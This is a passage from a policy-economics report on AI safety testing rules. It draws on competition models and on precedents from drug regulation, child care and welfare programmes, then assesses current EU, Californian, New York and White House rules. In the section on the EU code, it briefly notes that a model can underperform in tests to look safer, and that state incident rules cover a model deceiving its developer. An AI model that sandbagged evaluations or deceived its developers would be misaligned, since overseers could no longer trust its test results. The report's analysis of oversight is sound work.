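One remedy is to protect the incumbent from competition for a limited time if the regulator approves the technology. Suppose the incumbent earns 50 a year from the old product and values each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's. Ten years of protection are then worth about 65% of a permanent monopoly. The incumbent would recommend the new technology if its own version earned more than about 77 a year during those ten years, even if it expected to lose the market to a rival afterwards. A regulator that knew the products' quality could open the market immediately, so the incumbent's protected profit is an information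 rent, which the regulator increases here in order to learn more.

The incumbent could also buy the firm with the best product. In the model, the incumbent pays nothing, because the regulator wouldn't believe the other firm if it stayed independent. The best product reaches the market, but the possibility of being bought for nothing gives new firms no reason to invent.

This result should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, with three or more firms, the regulator could learn everything if they all told the truth, because it could identify and ignore any single firm that disagreed with the others. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because it requires firms to lobby even when they have nothing to gain. Second, they exclude hard evidence. If a testing requirement produces results that the regulator can check, the regulator no longer has to rely on the incumbent's word.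 Such results become more valuable as competition makes recommendations less informative.

### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Competition also affects when firms release their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a system now and testing it first. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A test may miss a danger, and the rival doesn't see the result. The two systems tend to share flaws, as they might if both firms used similar methods. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the later market.

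The table applies the model to three invented cases. In each, a safe system earns $100 million per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $450 million in damages. These amounts halve when the firms share the market equally. In the first two cases, each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and tests are perfect. The early firm keeps 70% of the later market in the first case and 60% in the second. In the third, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25% chance that both are unsafe. Tests catch 70% of unsafe systems, and the early firm keeps 60% of the later market.

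| Case | Both release early | Both test first | Releases early alone | Tests while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large head start | 39 | 44 | 48.4 | 29.6 |
| Smaller head start | 39 | 44 | 41.2 | 36.8 |
| Shared risk, imperfect tests | 18.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 30 |

The figures are each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars. In the first case, a firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn $5 million less than if both had tested. In the second, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a fear of missing out.

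In the third case, each firm prefers to wait, because the other's release would show whether its own system is safe. Neither releases early, although each would earn more if both did. However, Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for the public if neither firm releases early.

A minimum that made both firms test first would raise their profits in the first case and could do so in the second. If both firms complied, the regulator would not have to compensate them for the delay. Liability may not be enough to make both firms test first. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability depends on how much of the benefit goes to customers. For example, if customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half of the harm. With two firms, this rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each can still gain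 by getting ahead of the other. They conclude that direct regulation may be justified.

### Leaving the scheme while rivals stay

A firm's gain from leaving a scheme depends on whether its competitors stay. Suppose a regulator requires testing before release, but a firm can avoid the rule by releasing from abroad to the same customers, with the same liability. With the large head start, each firm earns $44 million if both stay and $39 million if both leave, but a firm that leaves alone earns $48.4 million. To keep both in the scheme, the regulator would have to offer each firm $4.4 million or extend the rule to foreign releases. With the smaller head start, neither firm gains by leaving alone, but if one leaves, the other will follow.

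This matters for the condition on outside options, under which a higher minimum reduces rents only if safe developers have sufficiently better alternatives than risky ones. Choi and colleagues assume that firms don't know whether their systems are safe. In the first case, a firm that knew its system was safe would expect $173 million from leaving, including $18 million from its head start, while a firm that knew its system was dangerous would not want to release it. Competition therefore widens the gap between safe and risky developers' alternatives, as the condition requires, but only if dangerous systems are quickly found out and their developers pay for the damage. Otherwise, a risky developer could also profit from a head start.

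A firm may also expect a loss from staying out of the market. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With more competitors, each firm also puts a larger share of its resources into speed instead of safety. The researchers suggest that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up. Established developers that support a high minimum could therefore want to reduce this pressure as well as exclude competitors.

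Competition can also reduce a rent without any extra testing. Suppose the risky developer pays $10 million for a test with a 5% false-pass rate, hoping to earn $500 million from release. If it had to share that profit equally with one competitor, its expected profit from release would be $12.5 million, still more than the test costs. With two competitors, the expected profit would fall to $8.3 million, and the developer would not apply. But if a higher minimum drove both competitors out, the expected profit would return to $25 million, and the minimum would have to be strict enough to deter the developer without competition.

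Developers that compete have another reason to keep test results private. In the third case above, the firm that waits earns $30 million because it learns about its own system from its rival's release. Competitors could get some of the same benefit from published results, for example by learning of a flaw that their own systems probably share without paying for the test. A developer might therefore hide results from its competitors even if it did not want to mislead the regulator. Confidential reporting would remove this reason for secrecy, but outsiders could not then check whether the regulator had judged the results correctly.

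## What happened when other fields imposed the same hurdle on everyone?

Regulators outside AI have often imposed the same requirement on everyone, and economists have recorded who gave up or failed to meet it. The best evidence comes from medicines, child care and welfare benefits. Most of it concerns exit and quality, because few researchers have tried to measure information rents.

### A compulsory test for generic drugs

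The closest match to a uniform minimum is probably a testing rule that Chile phased in during the 2010s, which required the makers of many generic drugs to prove bioequivalence. A generic has the same active ingredient as the original brand, but the body may absorb it differently. The two are bioequivalent if the body absorbs them at about the same rate and to the same extent. Earlier rules covered safety and production standards but did not ensure that a generic worked as well as the original. The regulator enforced the new rule mainly by refusing to renew the five-year licences of drugs that lacked proof.

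The government hoped that patients would trust cheap generics more and that competition would lower prices. In *Quality Regulation and Competition*, Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre (2022) studied 1,780 drugs in 115 markets between 2010 and 2017, counting each active ingredient as a market. Deadlines and renewal dates varied, so they could compare markets where the rule was already in force with markets where it was not yet.

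The rule reduced the number of drugs by 21% and raised the average price paid by 13%. In the smaller half of the markets, the number of drugs fell by 30% and prices rose by 26%. In the larger half, the number fell by 13%, and the change in prices was too small to distinguish from chance.

Small markets suffered more because the test cost about the same regardless of a drug's sales. It cost between $48,000 and $240,000 per drug, while the median drug brought in $99,100 a year. Atal and colleagues estimate that it cost about $185,000 for a drug made in a developing country. At their 5% discount rate, that is worth paying only if the drug earns more than about $9,300 a year indefinitely. They estimate that 44% of generics earned too little to cover the annual equivalent of the cost. For drugs made in developed countries, the estimated cost was only $6,600 because Chile often accepted proof from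 places such as the United States and the European Union.

### Which drugs left?

A fall in the number of drugs is good if the ones that left were bad. Atal and colleagues estimate that 96% of branded generics, which sell under a trade name, met the standard before the rule, compared with 67% of unbranded generics. Combining these figures with the changes in their market simulation gives a rough count of the good drugs that Chile lost or gained.

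| Per 100 generics before the rule | Below the standard | Change in total number | Implied change in number of good drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branded | 4 | −16 | −12 |
| Unbranded | 33 | −28 | +5 |

Among unbranded generics, the rule did much of what its supporters wanted. Bad drugs left the market, patients became willing to pay more for the rest, and manufacturers therefore began selling good drugs that had not been worth selling before. Leland's theory of minimum standards predicts this effect. The 401 customers surveyed outside pharmacies rated certified generics above uncertified ones, so at least some of them understood what the certificate meant.

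Among branded generics, the same rule drove out about three good drugs for every bad one. Much of this loss of good drugs was due to the cost of the test. If testing had been free, the number of good branded generics would have fallen by about 4 per 100 instead of 12, and the number of good unbranded ones would have risen by about 13 instead of 5. A uniform test can therefore improve one part of a market and mostly shrink another, depending on how many bad products each part contained before the test.

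These estimates of quality come from a model, because nobody had tested most of the drugs that left. The model classifies a drug as one that would have failed the test if it disappeared when it should have been profitable. This may be reasonable for generics, but it would be risky for AI, because a safe developer with a good alternative abroad would also abandon a profitable market and be wrongly classified as dangerous.

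There is little direct evidence that quality improved. An earlier version of *Quality Regulation and Competition* reported no significant effect on observed outcomes related to drug quality. The 2022 version found no increase in recalls or adverse health events, but these mostly reflect safety, while the test concerned how well a drug works. The earlier version also found that sales fell by 20%, whereas the 2022 version found no significant change.

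### Was the Chilean rule worth it?

Despite the higher prices, Atal and colleagues estimate that the rule made Chile better off by $35 million to $63 million a year, depending on whether patients' remaining distrust of generics is treated as a real loss or a mistake. This counts against Berk and van Binsbergen's argument that customers lose when a standard removes bad sellers. In their model, nobody with the necessary skill is waiting to enter, but in Chile good generics could replace some of the bad ones.

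Atal and colleagues also simulated a disclosure policy that requires every maker to test its drug but lets it keep selling a drug that fails, as long as patients know the result. The number of unbranded generics then falls by only 3.5%, and patients do slightly better than under the minimum standard. Total welfare is lower, because more firms stay in the market and each has its own fixed and testing costs.

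Most of the benefit to patients thus came from learning which drugs were good, and the regulator could have provided that information without banning any drugs. Disclosure would probably do less for AI safety. A patient who knows that a pill is second-rate can buy another, but many of the people an AI system might harm are not its customers and have no say in whether anyone uses it.

Subsidising the test would have kept more firms in business. In the simulation, a full subsidy reduces the loss of firms from 32.6% to 18.2% in small markets, and from 18.2% to 13.3% in large ones. Patients gain, but total welfare is slightly lower than without the subsidy if each dollar of public money costs society an extra 20 cents. The earlier examples used a higher figure, 30 cents, so a regulator that subsidised AI tests could not assume that keeping more developers in the market would justify the expense.

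Chile also had trouble carrying out the tests. The government extended most of its original deadlines, partly because laboratories could not keep up. A high minimum for AI could lead to similar delays if few outside testers were able to examine the most advanced systems.

### The same rule in rich and poor areas

American states regulate child care centres, for example by limiting the number of children per carer. These rules resemble a testing requirement because they specify a provider's inputs, and parents cannot easily judge the quality of the care. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) tracks individual centres and local markets over time to separate the effect of the rules from lasting differences between states.

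The staffing rules reduced the number of childcare centres, especially in poorer areas, and improved the quality of care, especially in richer ones. Parents with higher incomes can pay for the extra staff, so their centres comply and stay open. Centres in poorer areas are more likely to close because of the rules, and the children who attended them don't benefit from higher standards elsewhere.

Average quality among the surviving centres therefore overstates the benefit. Suppose a town has ten centres rated 5 for quality and ten rated 3. If a new rule closes five of the lower-rated centres and changes nothing else, average quality rises from 4 to about 4.3, although no child's care has improved. A regulator that judged an AI testing rule by the safety of the systems still on the market could make the same mistake, especially if the missing systems were still available from abroad.

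AI developers might respond to a uniform rule in a similar way if each additional language or use raised the cost of testing. A developer would probably pay for tests in English, which many of its customers speak. It might withdraw from a language with few speakers, or leave those speakers to an untested competitor.

### American drugs after 1962

Chile's rule applied mostly to products already on sale, whereas proposals for AI usually involve testing before release. The best-known precedent for such testing is the law the United States passed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe.

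The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already block a drug whose maker had not shown it to be safe, but it had at most 180 days to do so. The 1962 law also required makers to prove that a drug was effective, removed the time limit, and gave the agency control over how companies ran their trials.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared.

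Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary of Peltzman's work, reports that the law did not reduce the proportion of ineffective drugs, which suggests that it kept out effective drugs as well as useless ones. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which is critical of the rules, quotes Peltzman comparing their effect to "an arbitrary marketing quota". If one new drug in ten was ineffective both before and after the law, 22.5 of the 25 missing drugs would have worked.

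Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

### How reliable is Peltzman's result?

The study was controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) responded to it in the same journal. According to a 1977 Cato Institute essay, policy specialists gave attempts to evaluate the policy an "exceedingly chilly reception".

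One weakness of Peltzman's model is that the number of new drugs had already fallen from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The later average of 16 is about 40% below that low point, but the model attributes a 61% fall to the law. It treats the earlier fall as part of a normal cycle and predicts a recovery, but it is based on only 15 years of data. If companies were running out of easy discoveries, the recovery might never have come, even without the law.

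A comparison with Britain, which did not adopt the American law, supports Peltzman's view that the law had a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. That ratio fell by 54%, close to the model's estimate. Peltzman thinks the comparison may understate the effect, because British companies also sold to Americans and might have dropped a drug that was too expensive to get approved in the United States.

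The evidence on drug quality is weaker than the evidence on the number of new drugs. Peltzman relied largely on market data, reasoning that if doctors had overestimated a new drug, they would buy less of it once they had experience with it. This method misses any useless drug that doctors never recognised as useless. Peltzman also checked the results against expert evaluations of drugs and reached the same conclusion. However, the 1973 paper leaves out the law's effects on safety, which is a serious omission for a regulator worried about catastrophes.

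More recent evidence comes from cases where regulators relaxed their requirements. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after the United States made it easier to sell generics in 2017, more firms entered the market and prices fell. Easier entry for generics discourages innovation, because a new drug earns less once copies appear, but the benefits of competition outweighed this effect. The paper also finds that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 brought very large net benefits. But in a pandemic, even a few months' delay causes many deaths, so this result is a poor guide to how much testing to require in ordinary times.

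If Peltzman was right about quality, one possible explanation is that drug companies do not know which of their products work when they start testing them. Bates and colleagues pointed out that companies rarely have this knowledge. A higher cost of approval then deters good and bad projects alike, and only a trial can show which are good. Similarly, if AI developers did not know how risky their systems were, raising the minimum would reduce the number of systems without making the remaining ones safer, unless the tests caught dangerous systems or showed developers what to repair.

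### Making people apply

Governments also use ordeals, such as tedious applications, to decide who receives benefits. Two studies of them reached opposite results.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a programme that gave money to poor households. In some villages, the government automatically enrolled households that passed a test based on their possessions. In others, households had to apply before they could take the same test. The people who received the money were substantially poorer in the villages where households had to apply.

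The researchers also made it more burdensome to apply in some villages, but this did not improve the results further. According to their model, this is because most of the households that stayed away were not poor and expected to fail the test, so even a small effort was not worthwhile.

Suppose the money is worth $200 to any household and applying costs $5 in time and travel. A household with a 60% chance of passing expects to gain $115 by applying, while one with a 2% chance expects to lose $1. Doubling the cost to $10 would not change which household applies. Similarly, once an accurate test of AI systems keeps dangerous developers away, making it longer only adds to safe developers' costs.

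The second study found that a hurdle could keep out the wrong people. The US Social Security Administration has closed some of the field offices where people could get help applying for disability benefits. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared the surrounding areas before and after the closures. The number of applicants fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%.

Suppose 100 people in an area used to apply and 50 qualified. After the closure, 90 apply and 42 qualify. If the closure did not affect decisions on the remaining applications, eight of the ten people who gave up would have qualified. But some of the 90 may have been rejected because nobody helped them with the paperwork. In that case, the closure deterred fewer deserving people but led to more wrong rejections.

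By the programme's own standards, the extra burden therefore made targeting worse. The number of recipients fell most among people with moderately severe conditions and little education, and longer queues at neighbouring offices seem to have mattered more than longer journeys. The burden sorted people partly by how well they could cope with an application rather than by how much they needed the money.

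A testing requirement with a lot of paperwork could likewise sort AI developers by size instead of safety. The Indonesian result is more encouraging for uniform testing, but it depended on an effective test and on households knowing fairly well whether they would pass. The stakes were also small, whereas a dangerous developer may have hundreds of millions of dollars to gain.

### Has anyone measured the rent?

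None of these studies reports an information rent, and neither does Duflo and colleagues' experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, although it measured how often auditors concealed the truth. Measuring a rent requires estimating what a fully informed regulator would have done.

*Incentive Regulatory Policies* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2002) studies urban bus networks in France, where public authorities pay private firms to run the service. Some cities paid their operator a fixed price, which rewards cutting costs but leaves low-cost operators a rent. Others reimbursed the operator's costs, which removes the rent but also the incentive to cut costs.

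Gagnepain and Ivaldi used Laffont and Tirole's theory to estimate how inefficient each operator was, how hard its managers worked and how much it cost society to raise public money. They then calculated the best contract for each network, first for a city that knew the operator's type and then for one that did not. Reimbursement contracts did worse than both, and fixed-price contracts fell between the two, so they suggested that cities using fixed-price contracts might be better informed than the rest.

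This shows that hidden information has effects large enough to estimate, and that the kind of contract matters. It doesn't show that a higher minimum reduces rents, because the cities were choosing how to pay for a service, not how much testing to require.

The Chilean study contains most of what is needed to estimate a rent from hidden quality. A regulator that knew a drug was substandard could have banned it, so any profit above the maker's next best option came from the regulator's ignorance. Atal and colleagues estimate that the average generic earned $50,800 a year before fixed costs. If a substandard drug earned as much, and its maker had no other use for the factory's capacity, its rent would have been up to $50,800 a year. This estimate is crude because unbranded generics were much cheaper than branded ones and probably earned less.

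The Chilean rule would have eliminated that rent by revealing which drugs were substandard. A stricter standard could not have further reduced the rent of a drug that had already left the market. This supports compulsory testing, but not setting the requirement above the efficient level.

There is also no evidence here on the condition for case B, that safe developers have sufficiently better outside options than risky ones. Atal and colleagues assume that good and bad generics of the same kind have the same costs, and they do not estimate what each could earn elsewhere. A regulator that wanted to rely on the condition would have to collect this information itself, for instance by comparing what developers earned in countries with different rules.

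### How similar is AI testing?

The welfare programmes deal with households. The other settings involve firms, but they differ from AI in who bears the risk, how many firms there are and what happens when one leaves.

| Setting | Who bears most of the risk | Number of firms | What a firm can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generics in Chile | Patients | 101 laboratories, about 12 firms per market | Stop selling the drug in Chile |
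| Child care in the US | Children at the centre | Many, mostly local | Close |
| New drugs in the US | Patients | Many, but far fewer for each disease | Abandon the drug or sell it abroad |
| Buses in France | Taxpayers and passengers | Mainly a few large groups | Turn down the contract |
| Advanced AI | Customers and the wider public | A few leading developers | Release from abroad, perhaps to the same users |

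Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine why mandatory testing and approval are workable for drugs. This is partly because a drug stays the same after approval. In Chile, any change to a drug's formula or production method required a new certificate. But developers and their customers constantly modify AI models, and even a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves. A regulator would have to decide which changes required another test. If it required too few retests, the original result would soon mean little, and if it required too many, testing would cost far more than the initial requirement.

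The risks of drugs are also more familiar than those of AI. Researchers know how to look for liver damage, for example, and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI may pose some dangers that nobody has imagined, so no test looks for them and nobody can estimate their probability. Even a minimum that required extensive testing could miss such a danger, whereas Chile's test addressed a precise question and used an original drug as the benchmark.

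Drug companies also have less opportunity to hide what they learn, because the regulator sees their trials and results on roughly the same schedule as they do. A company that expects to seek approval for many future products has a further reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, as might AI developers that release new models often. But drug companies do not always keep their promises after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments.

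The most important difference between drugs and AI may be how easily companies can avoid the requirement. A company cannot easily sell an unapproved drug to many Americans, because doctors, pharmacies and insurers would refuse to handle it, but an AI company can serve customers over the internet from another country. The largest developers may be easier to watch than this suggests, since training their models takes huge amounts of computing power, which data centres and regulators could monitor. If training needed less computing power, more developers could escape notice.

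The small number of leading developers makes supervision easier but would make it harder to learn whether a testing rule worked. Atal and colleagues could measure the effect of Chile's rule because it reached 115 markets at different times. If an AI regulator imposed one requirement on a handful of developers on the same day, nobody could reliably separate its effect from other changes in the industry. Introducing the rule in stages, for instance to medical uses a year before financial ones, would let researchers compare uses it covered with uses it didn't yet cover.

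## Do current AI testing rules meet the conditions?

No AI rule in force in December 2026 closely resembles the uniform minimum in the earlier examples. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to test them. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. The US federal government offers voluntary tests. Lawmakers and officials designed these rules to prevent harm and make developers more open, so any effect on information rents would be a by-product.

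### Europe requires good tests

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024). They can show that they comply by following an official code of practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

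Many of the testing requirements in the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) concern the quality of the tests. Results must be accurate, reproducible and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, because a model that underperforms in tests can look safer than it is. An official who applies the code therefore has to judge whether the tests were good enough, while the regulator in the two-developer model only had to count units of testing.

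The standard also changes over time. The code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever the developers of these models accept as best. A developer that invents a better test may therefore raise the requirement for everyone, including itself. This could discourage developers that find testing expensive from inventing better tests, but it could encourage one that finds testing cheap and wants to burden its rivals.

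Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. However, its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use formal powers when those are not enough.

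### California and New York let developers write the plan

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it applies safeguards and how it uses outside assessors. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.

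SB 53 doesn't require a specific amount of testing. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. If it plans to run three rounds of tests, it can avoid the legal risk of falling short by promising only one. A modest promise is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a safe developer that needs only one round or from a risky one that wants to save money.

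New York's RAISE Act copies most of these duties. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement required by this licence-like rule covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models.

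The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a later bill introduced in May, comes closer to a uniform minimum. It would require the regulator to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, and these would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That wording suggests that the regulator would weigh risks against costs, and it offers no obvious basis for setting standards above the efficient level to reduce rents.

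### Washington offers a voluntary test

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners.

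The 30 days are a maximum. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

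On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on safety controls, including checks by an independent outside auditor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat that let most pollution violations through.

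| Rule | Who is covered | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that meet other criteria | Developers, for their own tests | €15 million or 3% of turnover, and loss of the market |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Developers, for their own compliance | $1 million per violation |
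| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers, who also fund the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| White House framework | Developers of models with advanced hacking abilities, if they agree | Government, for its own tests | None |

### Sorting by computing power

Coverage under the European and state rules depends mainly on how much computing power a developer used to train its model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the EU's threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the two states. Computing power is measurable, so the regulator doesn't have to persuade anyone to reveal how risky a model is. Such a threshold is a form of public sorting rather than screening. It involves no rent, but the regulator also learns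 nothing from it about which of the covered developers are safe.

The states' revenue threshold also has the benefit of exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of the duties, whose fixed costs could otherwise drive out small safe developers.

A threshold can also change what developers build. Suppose training a model past the threshold makes it worth $20 million more, and compliance costs the safe developer $10 million and the risky one $30 million. The safe developer then crosses the threshold and the risky one stops just below it, so the threshold separates them but exempts the risky developer from the rules.

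Better training methods make this easier. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that models trained with less computing power may come to match today's leaders. It recommends that the regulator eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. The White House framework already uses a capability threshold for hacking. Developers would probably find it harder to stay just below that threshold because it is classified, but the government has to test a model to know whether it crosses it.

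### Is there a reward for looking safe?

The EU's code contains the clearest opportunity for an information rent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless they have already shown that it is as safe as a comparable one, or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Developers of similarly safe models also don't have to publish summaries of their risk reports. The code's definition lets a developer use its private information to judge whether two models are similar.

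The exemption spares safe developers some unnecessary work, but a risky developer also gains if it can get the exemption. In the earlier example, one round of testing is efficient for the safe developer and three for the risky one, and each round costs $15 million. Suppose an exempt developer runs one round, everyone else runs three, and every risky developer applies for the exemption. Each risky developer that gets the exemption saves $30 million but exposes the public to $60 million of expected harm, a net loss of $30 million.

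| Rule | Average loss for each pair of one safe and one risky developer ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Exemption, no false claims succeed | 0 |
| Exemption, a third of false claims succeed | 10 |
| Exemption, all false claims succeed | 30 |
| Two rounds for everyone | 10 |
| Three rounds for everyone | 15 |

The exemption is better than two rounds for everyone, the efficient common level, if fewer than a third of false claims succeed. It is better than three rounds for everyone, which would eliminate the risky developer's gain, if fewer than half succeed. A demanding uniform minimum therefore makes most sense where a regulator cannot tell true safety claims from false ones. But even if every false claim succeeded, two rounds for everyone would cost society less than three.

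The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator creates a similar temptation, because a developer that doesn't want one has little reason to search hard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that few organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely. The think tank interface wanted the code to require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. That would make it easier to check a developer's claim that it found no one, but the developer could still spend the four weeks approaching evaluators it expected to refuse.

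California's SB 53 gives developers less to gain. Compliance brings no protection from liability or faster permission, and a developer that writes a weak framework saves only the cost of the tests it avoids. That saving is not an information rent as defined here, because the developer doesn't need to hide its risk to get it. Even a regulator that knew the developer was risky could not order it to test more under SB 53.

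### Are the penalties large enough?

To deter the risky developer in the example, the expected penalty must exceed the $30 million it would gain by posing as safe. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, so a 2% chance of that fine would cancel the gain. For a developer with a turnover of $500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would not be enough even if the Commission caught every offender.

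The Commission's power to remove a model from the market could matter more to a small developer. If release is worth $100 million, a 30% chance of losing all of it would be enough. But the developer would keep whatever it had earned before the Commission acted, so the chance would have to be higher than 30%.

The state fines are much smaller. Even if detection were certain, it would take fines for 30 violations in California or 11 in New York to cancel a $30 million gain. A developer that fails to file its New York disclosure statement faces a further $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). OpenAI's review of its agents' records was costing more than $500,000 a day, so two days of it cost more than California's largest fine for one violation. Bad publicity may worry large developers more than either state's fines.

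### Does testing cost risky developers more?

The EU's rules probably cost risky developers more than safer ones, because developers must reduce the risks they find as well as look for them. California's rules may not, because publishing a framework costs about the same whatever the risk, and a risky developer can limit its other costs by setting lenient thresholds for when it must act.

The size of the difference is harder to establish. OpenAI's daily figure would come to more than $180 million over a year, but it covers one company's search for past misbehaviour, not the tests a model needs before release. It also doesn't show what a safer developer would pay. To apply the condition for case B, a regulator would need to know the extra cost of each unit of testing for a risky developer, but neither state requires developers to report what they spend on tests.

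ARI's plan would reveal part of the answer by having developers file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. They would also publish summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category. Companies would still be difficult to compare, since a high figure might come from a riskier model or a more careful developer.

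### Where else could a developer go?

For case B, safe developers need sufficiently better alternatives than risky ones. Current rules leave several alternatives, and none clearly favours safe developers.

A developer can stay out of Europe, but this saves it little more than the cost of compliance, because it could have sold the same model elsewhere anyway. The gap in outside options is then close to zero, as in case A. Leaving could even be more attractive to a risky developer if other countries scrutinize models less.

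A developer could also keep a dangerous model for its own research and profit from it without any customers. Both state laws require large developers to send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In Europe, models used only for internal processes can sometimes avoid the rules, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The White House framework concerns access before a model goes to outside partners, so a developer that uses its model only internally can avoid even the voluntary test. If dangerous models are also especially useful for research, internal use widens the gap by giving their developers more to gain from avoiding the test.

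Developers cannot avoid the duties in Europe by publishing a model's weights, because the duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk. California and New York count making a model available for copying as deployment. But publishing the weights weakens the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled.

### Can the regulator check?

The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can demand documents and have independent evaluators examine a model, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The evaluators could still find the evidence ambiguous, as METR did at Anthropic.

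Under SB 53, California receives documents but has no power to test a model itself, and it relies partly on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger, and a large developer must let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. These employees often know what the developer knows, so protecting them could narrow the gap in knowledge more cheaply than extra tests. But the fine is small, which limits what the state can do with a tip.

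Incident-reporting rules could also reduce the gap. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of their model's involvement. OpenAI took about four weeks to report the Medicare breach after learning of it, so it would have missed the deadline had the code applied. The state laws would probably not have covered the breach, because their definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

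A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident doesn't help while the developer is unaware of it, and may discourage the developer from looking. New York partly addresses this by starting its 72-hour deadline once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if the developer hasn't formally concluded that one has.

### The case for a compulsory minimum

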